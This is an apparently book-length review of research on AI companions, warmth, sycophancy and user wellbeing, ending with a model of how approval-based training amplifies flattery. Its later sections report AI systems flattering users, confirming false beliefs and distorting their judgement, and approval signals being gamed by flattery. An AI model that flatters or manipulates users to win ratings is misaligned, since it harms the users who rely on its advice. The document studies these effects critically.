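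The main worry in these studies is displacement. An hour with a chatbot might replace an hour of television, which probably matters little, or an hour with a friend. But people may also turn to a chatbot because they already have little company. Heavy users would see fewer people in either case, so researchers need to know whether chatbot use or time with other people changed first.

### A year on Character.AI

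For *Living with AI Companions*, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk with fictional or user-made characters. About 12 months later, 439 of them answered again. The researchers measured wellbeing with six items, on life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support. They also measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for company, and how much they confided in them.

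They then ran a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of a link between two things runs through a third. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later (a coefficient of 0.42, in SD). Those who used them intensively at the second survey had slightly lower wellbeing than their earlier answers would predict (−0.08). Multiplying the two steps gives the indirect association:

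0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03

Someone whose use was one SD above average at the start would therefore have wellbeing about 0.03 SD lower a year later by this route. A difference of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to about the 49th.

A second analysis tested whether chatbot use displaces time with people. More intensive users spent less time with people in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (0.14), which gives an indirect association of about −0.02. After the researchers accounted for time with people, an association of −0.06 remained, though it was not statistically significant. Reduced contact therefore accounts for about 30% of the total association, and the share is similar for companionship and confiding. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the link between chatbots and lower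 wellbeing is mainly due to reduced contact.

The analysis also can't establish the direction of either link, because people reported their current chatbot use, their time with others and their wellbeing in the same survey. As in Fang and colleagues' trial, adjusting for earlier scores can't account for later events. If a man's closest friend moved abroad in the eleventh month, he might spend less time with others and turn to a chatbot more, which could look as if chatbot use had displaced his time with people.

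The researchers also asked about time with people only in the second survey, so we can't tell whether it had fallen or whether heavy users had always had little of it. Half the wellbeing items are about loneliness, belonging or support, so some link between wellbeing scores and time with people was almost inevitable.

As a check, the researchers replaced people's use at the second survey with simulated values for earlier points in the year. The link between use and wellbeing stayed negative but weakened as those points moved closer to the first survey. We would expect this pattern if unhappiness leads people to use chatbots more, but also if heavy use does harm that soon fades.

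### What happened to the other 743 people

Of the original participants, 63% did not complete the second survey. Most of them had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them, and couldn't be reached. Over 90% of those still on the site took part again, which suggests that few people refused.

Even so, the people who returned had started with lower wellbeing, had used the chatbots less intensively, and were more likely to be single than those who did not. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, a year later. Part of this decline reflects who answered, because the first average includes everyone and the second includes only the less happy group that returned.

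The researchers corrected for dropout by estimating how likely each person was to return and adding a term based on that estimate to their equations. This works best with a variable that predicts returning but is unrelated to wellbeing. The number of tasks a person had previously completed on Prolific is a reasonable candidate. But no correction can reveal what happened to a heavy user who left the site because of a personal crisis, or because she had found a job and no longer needed the money. The study overstates the harm if the missing heavy users were mostly doing well, and understates it if they were mostly doing badly.

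### Does the loneliness come first?

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, could better establish the order of events because they surveyed people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Of the 2,149 people who answered at least once, 979 answered every time (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

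Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. Only the first link also appeared with a broader measure of social connection, so the evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question, and they describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

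They also recorded major life events, which the Character.AI study did not. After a breakup, people tended to feel less connected but did not use chatbots more. Breakups are therefore less likely to explain the results, though a quarrel or a bad month at work could still affect both loneliness and chatbot use.

Without a comparison group, a measured fall in users' contact with other people would be hard to interpret. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an analysis by the psychologist Valeria Pfeifer of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people. The number of words people spoke per day fell by about 338 each year from 2005 to 2019, a total drop of 28%, before Character.AI existed. To attribute a yearly decline among its users to the app, a study would have to show that they were losing more conversation than everyone else.

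The best evidence for displacement is still the trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people who gave up AI assistants saw other people in person more. The surveys are consistent with that result but add little, because they can't distinguish displacement from pre-existing loneliness.

### For whom is companionship linked to better wellbeing?

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users once, and 237 of them also donated conversations. Only 12% chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, yet 51% described their chatbot with words like "friend" or "partner". Of those who donated conversations, 93% had at least one that the researchers' software classed as companionship. The number of companion users a study finds therefore depends on how it identifies them.

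More intensive users had higher wellbeing in this survey, the opposite of what the year-long study of the same app suggests. But among people who used the app equally intensively, those who used it for company had lower wellbeing. Some of the contradiction may come from the survey's measure of intensity, which includes not only time spent with chatbots but also whether users are proud to tell others about them, which contented people may find easier. The year-long study also compared people with their own earlier wellbeing, and many of its heaviest users dropped out. Because the direction of the association changes with the study design, neither result is a reliable estimate of the app's effect on users.

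Zhang and colleagues found no sign that AI companions make up for a lack of friends. If they did, the gap in wellbeing between isolated and well-connected people should be smaller among those who use chatbots for company. The link between companionship and low wellbeing was stronger among users who said they confided more. In the conversations with the most personal disclosure, 61% of the content concerned emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. People who are already suffering have more distress to talk about, so these results don't show that confiding in a chatbot makes anyone worse. Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), is stronger than a single survey can justify.

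*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Sahandi and Banks reanalysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used AI socially, three quarters of them with a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT. They used a statistical method to sort people into five profiles based on how useful they found the AI, how enriching and in tune with them it felt, whether they thought it had feelings, and how far it had become part of who they were.

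The most attached group, about 30 people, was the least lonely, averaging 2.63 on a 7-point scale. The group that treated the AI most like a tool averaged 4.05. But differences between the groups accounted for only 4% of the variation in loneliness, compared with 34% of the variation in how close and cared for people felt through the AI. Feeling close and cared for is much nearer to felt alliance than to an outcome.

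The attached group also rated the AI's usefulness at 6.95 out of 7. They may warm to most things, including other people, and might be less lonely than average even without an AI. Zilcha-Mano's trait-like alliance would produce the same pattern. Even this group didn't clearly believe that the AI had feelings, so a mistaken belief that it did doesn't fully explain their attachment.

The two surveys' results can both be true because they compared different groups. Zhang and colleagues compared people who sought company from chatbots with people who used them for entertainment or other purposes. Sahandi and Banks compared people who all used AI socially but differed in how well the relationship seemed to be going. Lonely people may be more likely to look for a companion, and those who find one they like may be doing better than those who don't. Neither survey can show whether finding a companion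 they liked helped them.

### Reddit posts before and after Replika

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit posts to study people before and after they joined a companion's online community. The researchers found users who wrote about "my Replika" and collected everything those users had posted for a year before and a year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. They did the same for people who posted about general-purpose chatbots or voice assistants, and for people who posted about neither.

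Replika users might have been lonelier than the others to begin with, so the researchers *matched* them. From each person's earlier activity, vocabulary and expressions of distress, they estimated how likely that person was to become a Replika user, and compared only people with similar estimates. This left 1,984 Replika users. They then calculated the *difference in differences*:

effect = (change among Replika users) − (change among similar people)

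Suppose the share of lonely posts rises from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.4% among similar people (these figures are invented). The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 0.6 percentage points. Subtracting one increase from the other removes any stable difference between the groups and anything that affected all of Reddit equally.

Software trained on forums about loneliness and mental health classified the posts. Expressions of loneliness and suicidal thoughts rose more among Replika users than in any of the three comparison groups. The estimated extra rise was 0.44% to 0.58% for loneliness and 0.61% to 1.39% for suicidal thoughts. Replika users also began to write more about other people, which the researchers consider a possible benefit.

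This design is stronger than a single survey, but it assumes that the groups would have changed in the same way if neither had used a companion. People often start using one at a turning point in their lives. Yuan and colleagues interviewed a man who had lost his partner and chose a chatbot character with a similar outlook. His posts would probably have become lonelier that year even without the chatbot.

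The date of a person's first post about Replika is a further problem, because people may use Replika for months before they write about it, and some may first visit the forum when something goes wrong. The sample includes people who were posting in February 2023, when Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay and many users were distraught. The later posts also seem to include posts in the Replika forums, where loneliness is a natural subject even for people who are coping well. The study gives researchers a reason to look for harm in companion users, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much harm Replika causes.

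### What users say about it themselves

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of AI companions. One had run out of things to say to a friend, so he rehearsed with a character who resembled her, which helped him put his thoughts in order. A young woman said Replika had made her notice how hastily she made decisions, and that she had changed for the better. But she also no longer saw the need for friends. "I feel like Replika is enough for me," she said, though she also described trying to spend more time with people and ending up in bed, chatting with Replika.

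Her account shows why a single verdict on a relationship can mislead. She may be right that her decisions improved, and a questionnaire about decisions would record that benefit, but the Lubben scale, with AI excluded, would probably record a loss.

Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and reported in 2024 that 30 of them had said, without being asked, that Replika stopped them from attempting suicide. Similar claims by men in the Cambridge-Somerville study proved unreliable, but those men were guessing how decades of their lives would have gone. A student who was about to harm himself and stopped during a conversation is describing a much shorter chain of events, so his account deserves more weight. It still can't show whether Replika made such crises more or less common overall.

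An experiment also supports one of the benefits users describe. The Association for Psychological Science reports a 2026 study in which Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, and half talked to AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation, so preparing with AI encouraged contact with another person instead of replacing it. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and nothing else is available. She says it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

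### What companies can see in conversations

AI companies have records of far more conversations than any outside researcher could collect. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which OpenAI published alongside its trial with MIT, used automatic classifiers to search conversations for emotional cues. Most users in its sample talked to ChatGPT in a fairly neutral or practical way. A small group of heavy users often showed emotional cues, and an average across all users would hide this group.

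In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time. When something is this rare, small classification errors can greatly distort the estimate. If a classifier caught 90% of attached users and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, then among 100,000 users, 150 of whom were attached, it would flag 135 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The estimated rate would be more than seven times the true one. Companies therefore have to check samples by hand and publish the error rates along with the estimate.

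Anthropic's study of disempowerment, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, used classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Examples include confirming a false belief or writing a message to a partner that the user then sends unchanged. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Users tended to rate conversations with potential for distortion more highly than others, so high ratings don't show that a model leaves people's judgement intact.

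A classifier can track how often a user tells an AI she loves it, whether the AI ever disagrees with her, and whether she mentions having no one else. Unlike a survey, it doesn't depend on her memory, and it can follow millions of people from day to day. But it misses whatever users don't write down. If two users have the same conversation about inviting a colleague somewhere and only one sends the invitation, the classifier can't detect the difference unless they mention it later. It also can't tell whether a user who stops writing is busy with friends or too depressed to type.

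Logs also contain no information on people who never used the product, and they cover only some of the AI use of people who use several products. To learn about outcomes, a company would have to link the logs, with users' permission, to questionnaires like those clinics use for routine outcome monitoring.

### When a companion changes overnight

Changes to a product can serve as *natural experiments*, in which something other than the researcher or the user decides who is affected. A user may quit an AI companion because he feels better or worse, but his mood does not cause a change that the company makes for everybody on the same day.

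After Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, many users felt that their companion had become someone else. Julian De Freitas, Noah Castelo and colleagues studied the reaction in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). The more strongly users felt this change in identity, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new version. In further studies, users of AI companions reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

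Some users reacted similarly to losing OpenAI's GPT-4o. In April 2025, the company reversed an update because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT that August, brought it back for paying users within days after protests, and retired it in February 2026. By then, the company said, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but some of them described the retirement as a bereavement. Others objected that they had lost a tool they worked well with, or that nobody had given them a choice.

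This distress is good evidence of attachment, but it doesn't show whether the relationship had helped or harmed users. People grieve even for partners who treated them badly, and anyone who loses a real source of support will be upset. The distress is itself a harm, though, so a fair account of a companion's effects should include the risk that the company will change the companion or shut it down.

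To learn about benefit, researchers would need to know how users were doing before the change and several months after it, compared with similar people whose companion stayed the same. Replika came close to creating such a comparison in March 2023, when it let only users who had joined before 1 February restore the old version. People who signed up on 31 January probably differed little from those who signed up a day later, so chance decided which of them could have the old companion back. If researchers had measured wellbeing in both groups, they could have estimated the effect of having that option almost as well as in a trial. But these people had known their companions for only a few weeks, so researchers could have learned little from the result about anyone who had been with Replika for years.

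## Trials that vary how warm or agreeable the AI is

Researchers can't ethically give clients in need a deliberately cold therapist, but they can give volunteers a cold chatbot. They can also change a chatbot's manner while leaving its other abilities nearly the same, which is hardly possible with a therapist. If feeling close to a helper is good for people in itself, those who get the warmer chatbot should end up better off.

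### Warmth as a dose

Kirk and colleagues ran a month-long trial comparing five versions of the same AI that differed in how relationship-seeking they were, meaning how much they acted to form a social bond. The trial randomly assigned each person to one version and to either emotional or political topics. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user. The coldest was formal and distant.

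To make these versions, the researchers used a *steering vector*. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, which it recalculates in each of its layers before producing a word. The researchers collected about 16,000 examples that each paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They then searched for a single list of numbers, the vector, to add to the model's own numbers in one layer. Adding it had to make relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it had to make them less likely. The researchers could then set the warmth of the model like the dose of a drug:

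steered numbers = original numbers + dose × vector

The doses in the trial were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and at 0 the model behaved as usual. Suppose a woman says she knows nobody in her new city. At −1, the AI might list clubs she could join. At 1, it might add that it remembers feeling lost in a new place too, and that it had been wondering how she was.

The researchers steered the model instead of telling it to be warm or cold, because a participant could then have asked it to behave differently. When they simulated such requests halfway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that higher doses of steering came across as more relationship-seeking, with little loss of coherence.

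The vector also affected how much the model flattered people. Average scores on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. People with a warm version were therefore probably talking to a more sycophantic one, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

### More understood, but no better off

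Participants talked to the AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% finished. The main comparison was between people given either of the two warm doses and people given either of the two cold ones. The outcomes in this table are in points out of 100, except for the two health measures.

| Outcome | Warm versions minus cold versions | Course over the month |
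|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (consistent with no difference) | No clear change in the difference |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell with all versions, faster with warm ones |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose with all versions, faster with warm ones |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |
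| Mood just after a conversation | +2.5 | Fell with warm versions |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) | Measured only before and after |
| Social health | 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) | Measured only before and after |

The score for feeling understood combines three weekly questions about whether people felt connected to the AI, thought it was aware of their thoughts and feelings, and felt it really understood them. The score is close to the bond in Bordin's definition of the alliance, but it doesn't cover agreement on goals or tasks. The emotional health score mainly reflects depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and the social health score reflects loneliness and contact with friends and family.

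People gradually tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more, so the warm versions lost most of their lead in engagement. A warmth dose of 0.5 produced the most engagement and attachment. People liked the AI less at a dose of 1, perhaps because so much emotion from a machine seemed false. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was as warm as a dose of about 0.3.

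People given a warm version of the AI clearly felt more understood, but their emotional health at the end of the month was no better than that of other participants. This null result is more informative than the one from the much smaller trial that compared Replika with word games. Kirk and colleagues had about 800 people in each group and could adjust for everyone's starting score, so their interval for emotional health extends only 0.05 SD in either direction.

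The interval for emotional health is narrow enough to test whether feeling understood by an AI helps as much as a good alliance with a therapist might. Suppose the whole correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome in therapy is causal and also applies to feeling understood by an AI. Suppose too that ratings of feeling understood have an SD of 25 points, a plausible assumption for a 100-point scale. The warm versions then raised those ratings by 10.3 ÷ 25, or 0.41 SD, and should have improved emotional health by 0.41 × 0.278, or about 0.11 SD. That is more than twice the interval's upper limit. Feeling more understood by a chatbot therefore seems to improve emotional health less, at least within a month, than the therapy correlation would suggest. The evidence against a similar gain in social health is weaker, because the upper limit there is 0.10 SD.

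But everyone in this comparison talked to an AI for a month, so it can't show whether that month was better than going without.

### The comparison with a single conversation

To estimate the effect of the month itself, Kirk and colleagues used a separate study of 1,506 people who talked to the AI once and answered questions again about a month later. They did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so those who signed up for 21 sessions may have had more free time or liked AI more than those who signed up for one.

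Several of the trial's more striking findings depend on this comparison. At the end of each study, people could stop or spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. After a month, 44% chose to say goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single conversation. People were also more interested in AI companionship after a month. Both results are consistent with growing attachment, but they might partly reflect differences in who signed up for each study.

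The same problem affects how to interpret the result for emotional conversations, which left people 0.06 SD worse off than political ones did. Kirk and colleagues suggest that talking about emotions took the place of something better rather than harming people directly, because people who discussed politics ended up about 0.09 SD healthier emotionally than those who talked to the AI once. The published interval for that gain is 0.08 to 0.25, which is so far from centred on 0.09 that at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

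### Wanting it more and liking it less

Addiction researchers distinguish *liking*, the pleasure someone gets from an activity, from *wanting*, the urge to do it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel driven to keep playing a machine he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues tested whether liking and wanting can also separate when people use AI. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the AI after each conversation, and wanting by asking each week how sad people were that their conversations were over. They then estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month.

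| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers regard the 23% whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signs of dependence. To express how much the warm versions added to this group, they used the *number needed to harm*, which is how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

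number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one. That is a rise of a little over 4 percentage points, for example from 21% to 25%. When they compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version to people who discussed politics with a cold one, the estimate was one more person for every 11, a rise of about 9 points.

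"Harm" is a strong word for this pattern, which comes from people's ratings of the AI and doesn't show that anyone's life got worse. The main classification also depends only on whether liking and wanting rose or fell, so a tiny change counts as much as a large one. It has no threshold for reliable change like the one therapy researchers use.

Another weakness in the measure of wanting is that sadness about the end of the conversations rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the AI. Someone who felt the same for three weeks and was then sorry to finish would count as wanting the AI more. People might also have been sad to lose a pleasant, paid routine. Neither point explains why the pattern was more common with warm versions, since the study ended for everyone. But the 23% figure probably overstates how many people would develop this pattern in ordinary use.

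The evidence for the number 23 is also fairly weak. The test looked only for an increase and gave a p-value of 0.025, so an ordinary 95% interval would extend almost to no difference. The evidence for the number 11 is stronger (p = 0.002), but that comparison changes the topic as well as the AI's warmth. When people chose whether to spend time saying goodbye, the average rates for warm and cold versions did not clearly differ.

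The rise in interest in future companionship seems a better sign of wanting. Interest rose 5.8 points more with warm versions of the AI, although people found those versions no more helpful and using them made people no healthier. A single conversation with a warm version had no clear effect on this interest a month later.

### An AI that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) varied agreement instead of warmth. The researchers gave each version of GPT-4o the same instructions about tone and style. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views and reasoning. The neutral version presented several perspectives, and a second pass by the model removed any approving language. The main trial also included a challenging version, which pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning.

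They began with three smaller studies of American adults. In the first, 228 people described a personal problem and rated what they would want from a conversation about it. They wanted understanding and encouragement much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical information about equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral version. The sycophantic version scored 0.54 SD higher on emotional support and 0.73 SD higher on making people feel validated, but no higher on information. It was therefore providing what people in the first study had wanted mainly from those close to them.

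In the third study, 592 people talked to one of the two versions and then imagined discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD). The researchers measured these expectations after one conversation and did not test whether people later discussed the problem with that person, or how it went.

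The fourth study, the main trial, lasted three weeks and included 1,364 people. A computer assigned them to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about things they were doing or considering that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. A good friend might well object to such choices, so an AI that always agreed could do harm.

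People consistently felt more understood by the sycophantic AI than by the neutral one, and the feeling grew over the three weeks. They also came 0.37 points closer, on a 7-point scale, to preferring it to friends and family for advice. But they felt no more understood by other people and were no more willing to accept that they might be wrong (intellectual humility). The three versions did not differ in their effect on how good people felt in general.

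People with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real social contact than people with the neutral AI, averaging 5.51 out of 7 rather than 5.70. A drop of that size (0.20 SD) would move someone from average satisfaction to below about 58% of people. The groups did not differ in how much time they spent with others, so the trial found no sign that AI use was replacing time with people.

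Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a flattering AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was 0.13 points. The gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction between the groups. But the researchers didn't assign the size of the gap, and a bad week with friends could have lowered both people's satisfaction and how understood they felt by other people, whatever the AI did.

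The researchers also considered whether the AI had turned people against those they were quarrelling with. In another study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person more. That makes this explanation less likely, though blame might still build up over 12 conversations.

The finding about satisfaction needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and of the trial's four main outcomes, only the preference for advice from AI clearly changed. The researchers tracked satisfaction weekly, but the group without AI answered only the first and last surveys, so the reported difference is between the sycophantic and neutral versions of the AI. The sycophantic version may have made people less satisfied with their friends, or the neutral version more satisfied.

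### Why feeling understood rose in one trial and fell in the other

Over the weeks, people felt less understood by the AI in Kirk and colleagues' trial, by an average of 1.7 points out of 100 each week, but slightly more understood in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. Perhaps people tire of displays of warmth, such as an AI claiming to remember its childhood, but continue to enjoy being told they are right.

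That can't be the whole explanation, because the trends also appeared in people who didn't have the warm or sycophantic version. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, feeling understood also fell with the cold versions, though more slowly. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, feeling understood also rose with the neutral version. So the main cause is probably something that people with different versions had in common.

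The results may differ because of what people talked about. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial always discussed personal matters, while half of those in Kirk and colleagues' trial debated British policy with an AI that always argued for the proposal. The schedule may also matter, since talking every weekday may become a chore sooner than talking four times a week. The trials also used different models and asked different questions. The questions could matter because a person can feel understood during a conversation but feel little connection by the end of the week. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about each conversation as soon as it ended, while Kirk and colleagues asked people on Fridays to look back over the week and included questions about connection.

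Memory is an unlikely cause. Ibrahim and colleagues' AI remembered nothing between conversations, yet people felt increasingly understood by it. Half of Kirk and colleagues' participants had an AI with a memory. They noticed that it remembered them, but the memory had little effect on most outcomes.

The two trials found opposite trends, so it would be unwise to predict from either one how understood someone will feel after two years. But both found that changing the AI's manner made people feel more understood, and neither found that it improved their wellbeing.

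### A robot that joined in the exercises

A smaller study, *A Robotic Companion for Psychological Well-being* (Jeong, Aymerich-Franch and colleagues, 2023), had a more encouraging result. Its 70 participants lived with a robot for eight weeks. One version of the robot worked only as an assistant. The second was a coach that also gave instructions for positive psychology exercises, which are meant to build wellbeing rather than treat illness. The third offered the same exercises in the supportive manner of a companion.

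*A Robotic Companion for Psychological Well-Being* reports that the companion was the most effective of the three at building an alliance, improving wellbeing and making people more ready to change. *Designing and Deploying Robotic Companions to Improve Human Psychological Wellbeing* (Jeong, 2022) reports that the companion also reduced negative feelings. In this case, a stronger felt alliance did accompany a better outcome.

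But the companion differed from the coach in more than warmth. MIT Media Lab's *Robot Companion for Better Wellbeing* explains that the companion used gentler language and, instead of giving instructions, did each exercise first and then invited the user to join in. Watching someone do an exercise is a good way to learn it, even if you don't much like them. In Bordin's terms, the researchers changed the task along with the bond, so the better results could have come from either change.

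The study was also small. If the groups were about equal, each had around 23 people, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 SD. Small studies that do find a difference tend to exaggerate it. The robots were in American homes during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people had unusually little company, so a companion might have helped less at another time.

In an earlier study from the same project, *Deploying a robotic positive psychology coach to improve college students’ psychological well-being*, 35 students lived with a robot coach in their dormitories. Their alliance with the robot was associated with how well the exercises worked. This is consistent with the idea that the alliance matters, though here too the improvement may have come first.

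*Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* (2025) cites the companion study but argues that a robot doesn't have to be a companion to improve wellbeing. It also cites research in which people showed signs of becoming somewhat dependent on a companion robot, and suggests limiting time with such robots or designing them to seem more like a trainer or assistant. A robot may be able to combine these roles, since the companion in the 2023 study was friendly and still got people to do exercises.

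The results of all three studies fit the view of the alliance as a precondition. Kirk and colleagues' warm AI had no programme of exercises, so there was little that a better bond could make easier. The robot companion offered exercises, and people may have done them more willingly because they liked the robot, as clients with obsessive-compulsive disorder seem to do with exposure tasks. But the studies are very different, so to test the idea properly, researchers would have to vary an AI's warmth and the presence of exercises separately in the same trial.

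### Could the two large trials have missed a benefit?

Short, scheduled conversations may be a poor substitute for a real relationship. Kirk and colleagues' participants spent roughly two to three hours with the AI over the month, and they had to talk to it whether or not anything was troubling them. Someone who can talk to a warm AI at three in the morning after a quarrel may benefit in a way that a chat at a set time wouldn't show. The conversations were long enough to change how people felt about the AI, but they may have missed the times when a relationship matters. The trial may also have missed harms such as lost sleep or less time with friends, because ten minutes a day leaves plenty of time for both.

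Payment also kept people in the trials who would otherwise have stopped. The results therefore reflect the effect of giving a warm AI to people in general, including those who would never choose one. Before the trial, Kirk and colleagues asked participants what they thought of friendly, humanlike AI, and classed 56% as enthusiasts and 44% as sceptics. Adjusting for these attitudes barely changed the results, but that doesn't show whether enthusiasts gained more from a warm AI than sceptics.

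Both trials are also limited by their use of models from 2024. Kirk and colleagues needed a model whose inner workings they could alter, so they used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, while the other trial used a version of GPT-4o. Current models are far more capable and may give advice that helps people more. But that benefit would come from competence, and there is no obvious reason a better model would have to be warm or sycophantic to provide it. A more capable model might also be better at forming bonds, which could increase attachment as well as any benefit.

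Most participants were not ill, so they had little room to improve on scales of depression and anxiety. The same emotional health score was still sensitive enough to show small changes in this group, at least for the worse, since it differed by 0.06 SD between emotional and political topics.

A minority of users could still benefit without much change in the average. If one person in ten gained 0.4 SD from a warm AI and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.04 SD, which is within the interval for emotional health. People with little other company are the obvious candidates. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their main results did not differ for people with weaker social networks, but their main outcomes did not include loneliness or depression, the outcomes on which isolated people would have the most to gain.

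## What happens when AI is trained on user approval

In the trials of warm and agreeable AI, researchers chose the chatbot's manner, and users felt more understood but their wellbeing didn't improve. In commercial products, the manner comes largely from training, and developers train partly on people's ratings of the replies. A developer who trains a chatbot to make users feel understood therefore can't assume that their wellbeing will improve as the ratings rise.

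### How users' opinions enter training

Developers can let users rate a reply with stars or a thumbs-up. They can also have users or paid raters compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. In a *retention test*, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a chatbot and counts how many in each group come back.

To train on comparisons, a developer first fits a *reward model*, a second model that gives each reply a score. The scores have to predict people's choices, usually through this formula:

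probability of choosing reply 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score 2 − score 1))

Two replies with equal scores should each win half the time, and a reply that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time. In *reinforcement learning*, the chatbot then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

Felt alliance can therefore enter training even if no one fills in an alliance questionnaire. If a user presses thumbs-up because she felt understood, training rewards whatever made her feel that way. But none of these signals shows how her life goes afterwards. The woman who has moved to a new city might give a thumbs-up to the invitation her assistant drafted. If her colleague turned it down the next day, the developer would still learn only about the thumbs-up. Retention tests run for weeks and use random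 assignment, so they could measure outcomes, but they record only use.

### A small model of selection

Suppose a user's approval of a reply depends on how much it helps (B) and how much it flatters (V):

approval = B + V

Suppose also that B and V vary independently across the replies a chatbot might write, with variances of 1 and 3. (The variance is the square of the SD.) Replies then differ more in flattery than in help, and approval has a variance of 1 + 3 = 4. If a developer selects replies for approval, the share of the rise that comes from help is

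variance of B ÷ variance of approval = 1/4

The other three quarters is flattery. If flattery does the user no harm, she still gains, though only a quarter as much as her ratings suggest. But suppose each unit of flattery costs her *c* units of benefit, for example because she acts on bad advice. For each unit of approval gained, her true benefit then changes by

1/4 − c × 3/4 = (1 − 3c)/4

This is negative once *c* exceeds 1/3. The table shows what happens if the chatbot writes 4 or 16 replies to each message and sends the one with the highest approval, assuming both qualities follow bell curves.

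| | Best of 4 replies | Best of 16 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 2.06 | 3.53 |
| Change in true benefit if c = 0 | +0.51 | +0.88 |
| If c = 0.2 | +0.21 | +0.35 |
| If c = 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| If c = 0.5 | −0.26 | −0.44 |

In the last row, the developer sees approval rise by more when selection is stricter, while users end up worse off.

The variances are invented, and the model leaves out a good deal. For example, help and flattery may go together, since a kind word can comfort someone, and the harm from flattery may grow faster than its amount. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a more general result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. When training pressure is light, any behaviour changes in proportion to its covariance with the reward, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together. In the small model, the covariance with approval is 1 for help and 3 for flattery,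 so the split of one quarter to three quarters doesn't depend on assuming bell curves. Under heavy pressure, a few replies with extreme scores can dominate, and the direction of change can reverse.

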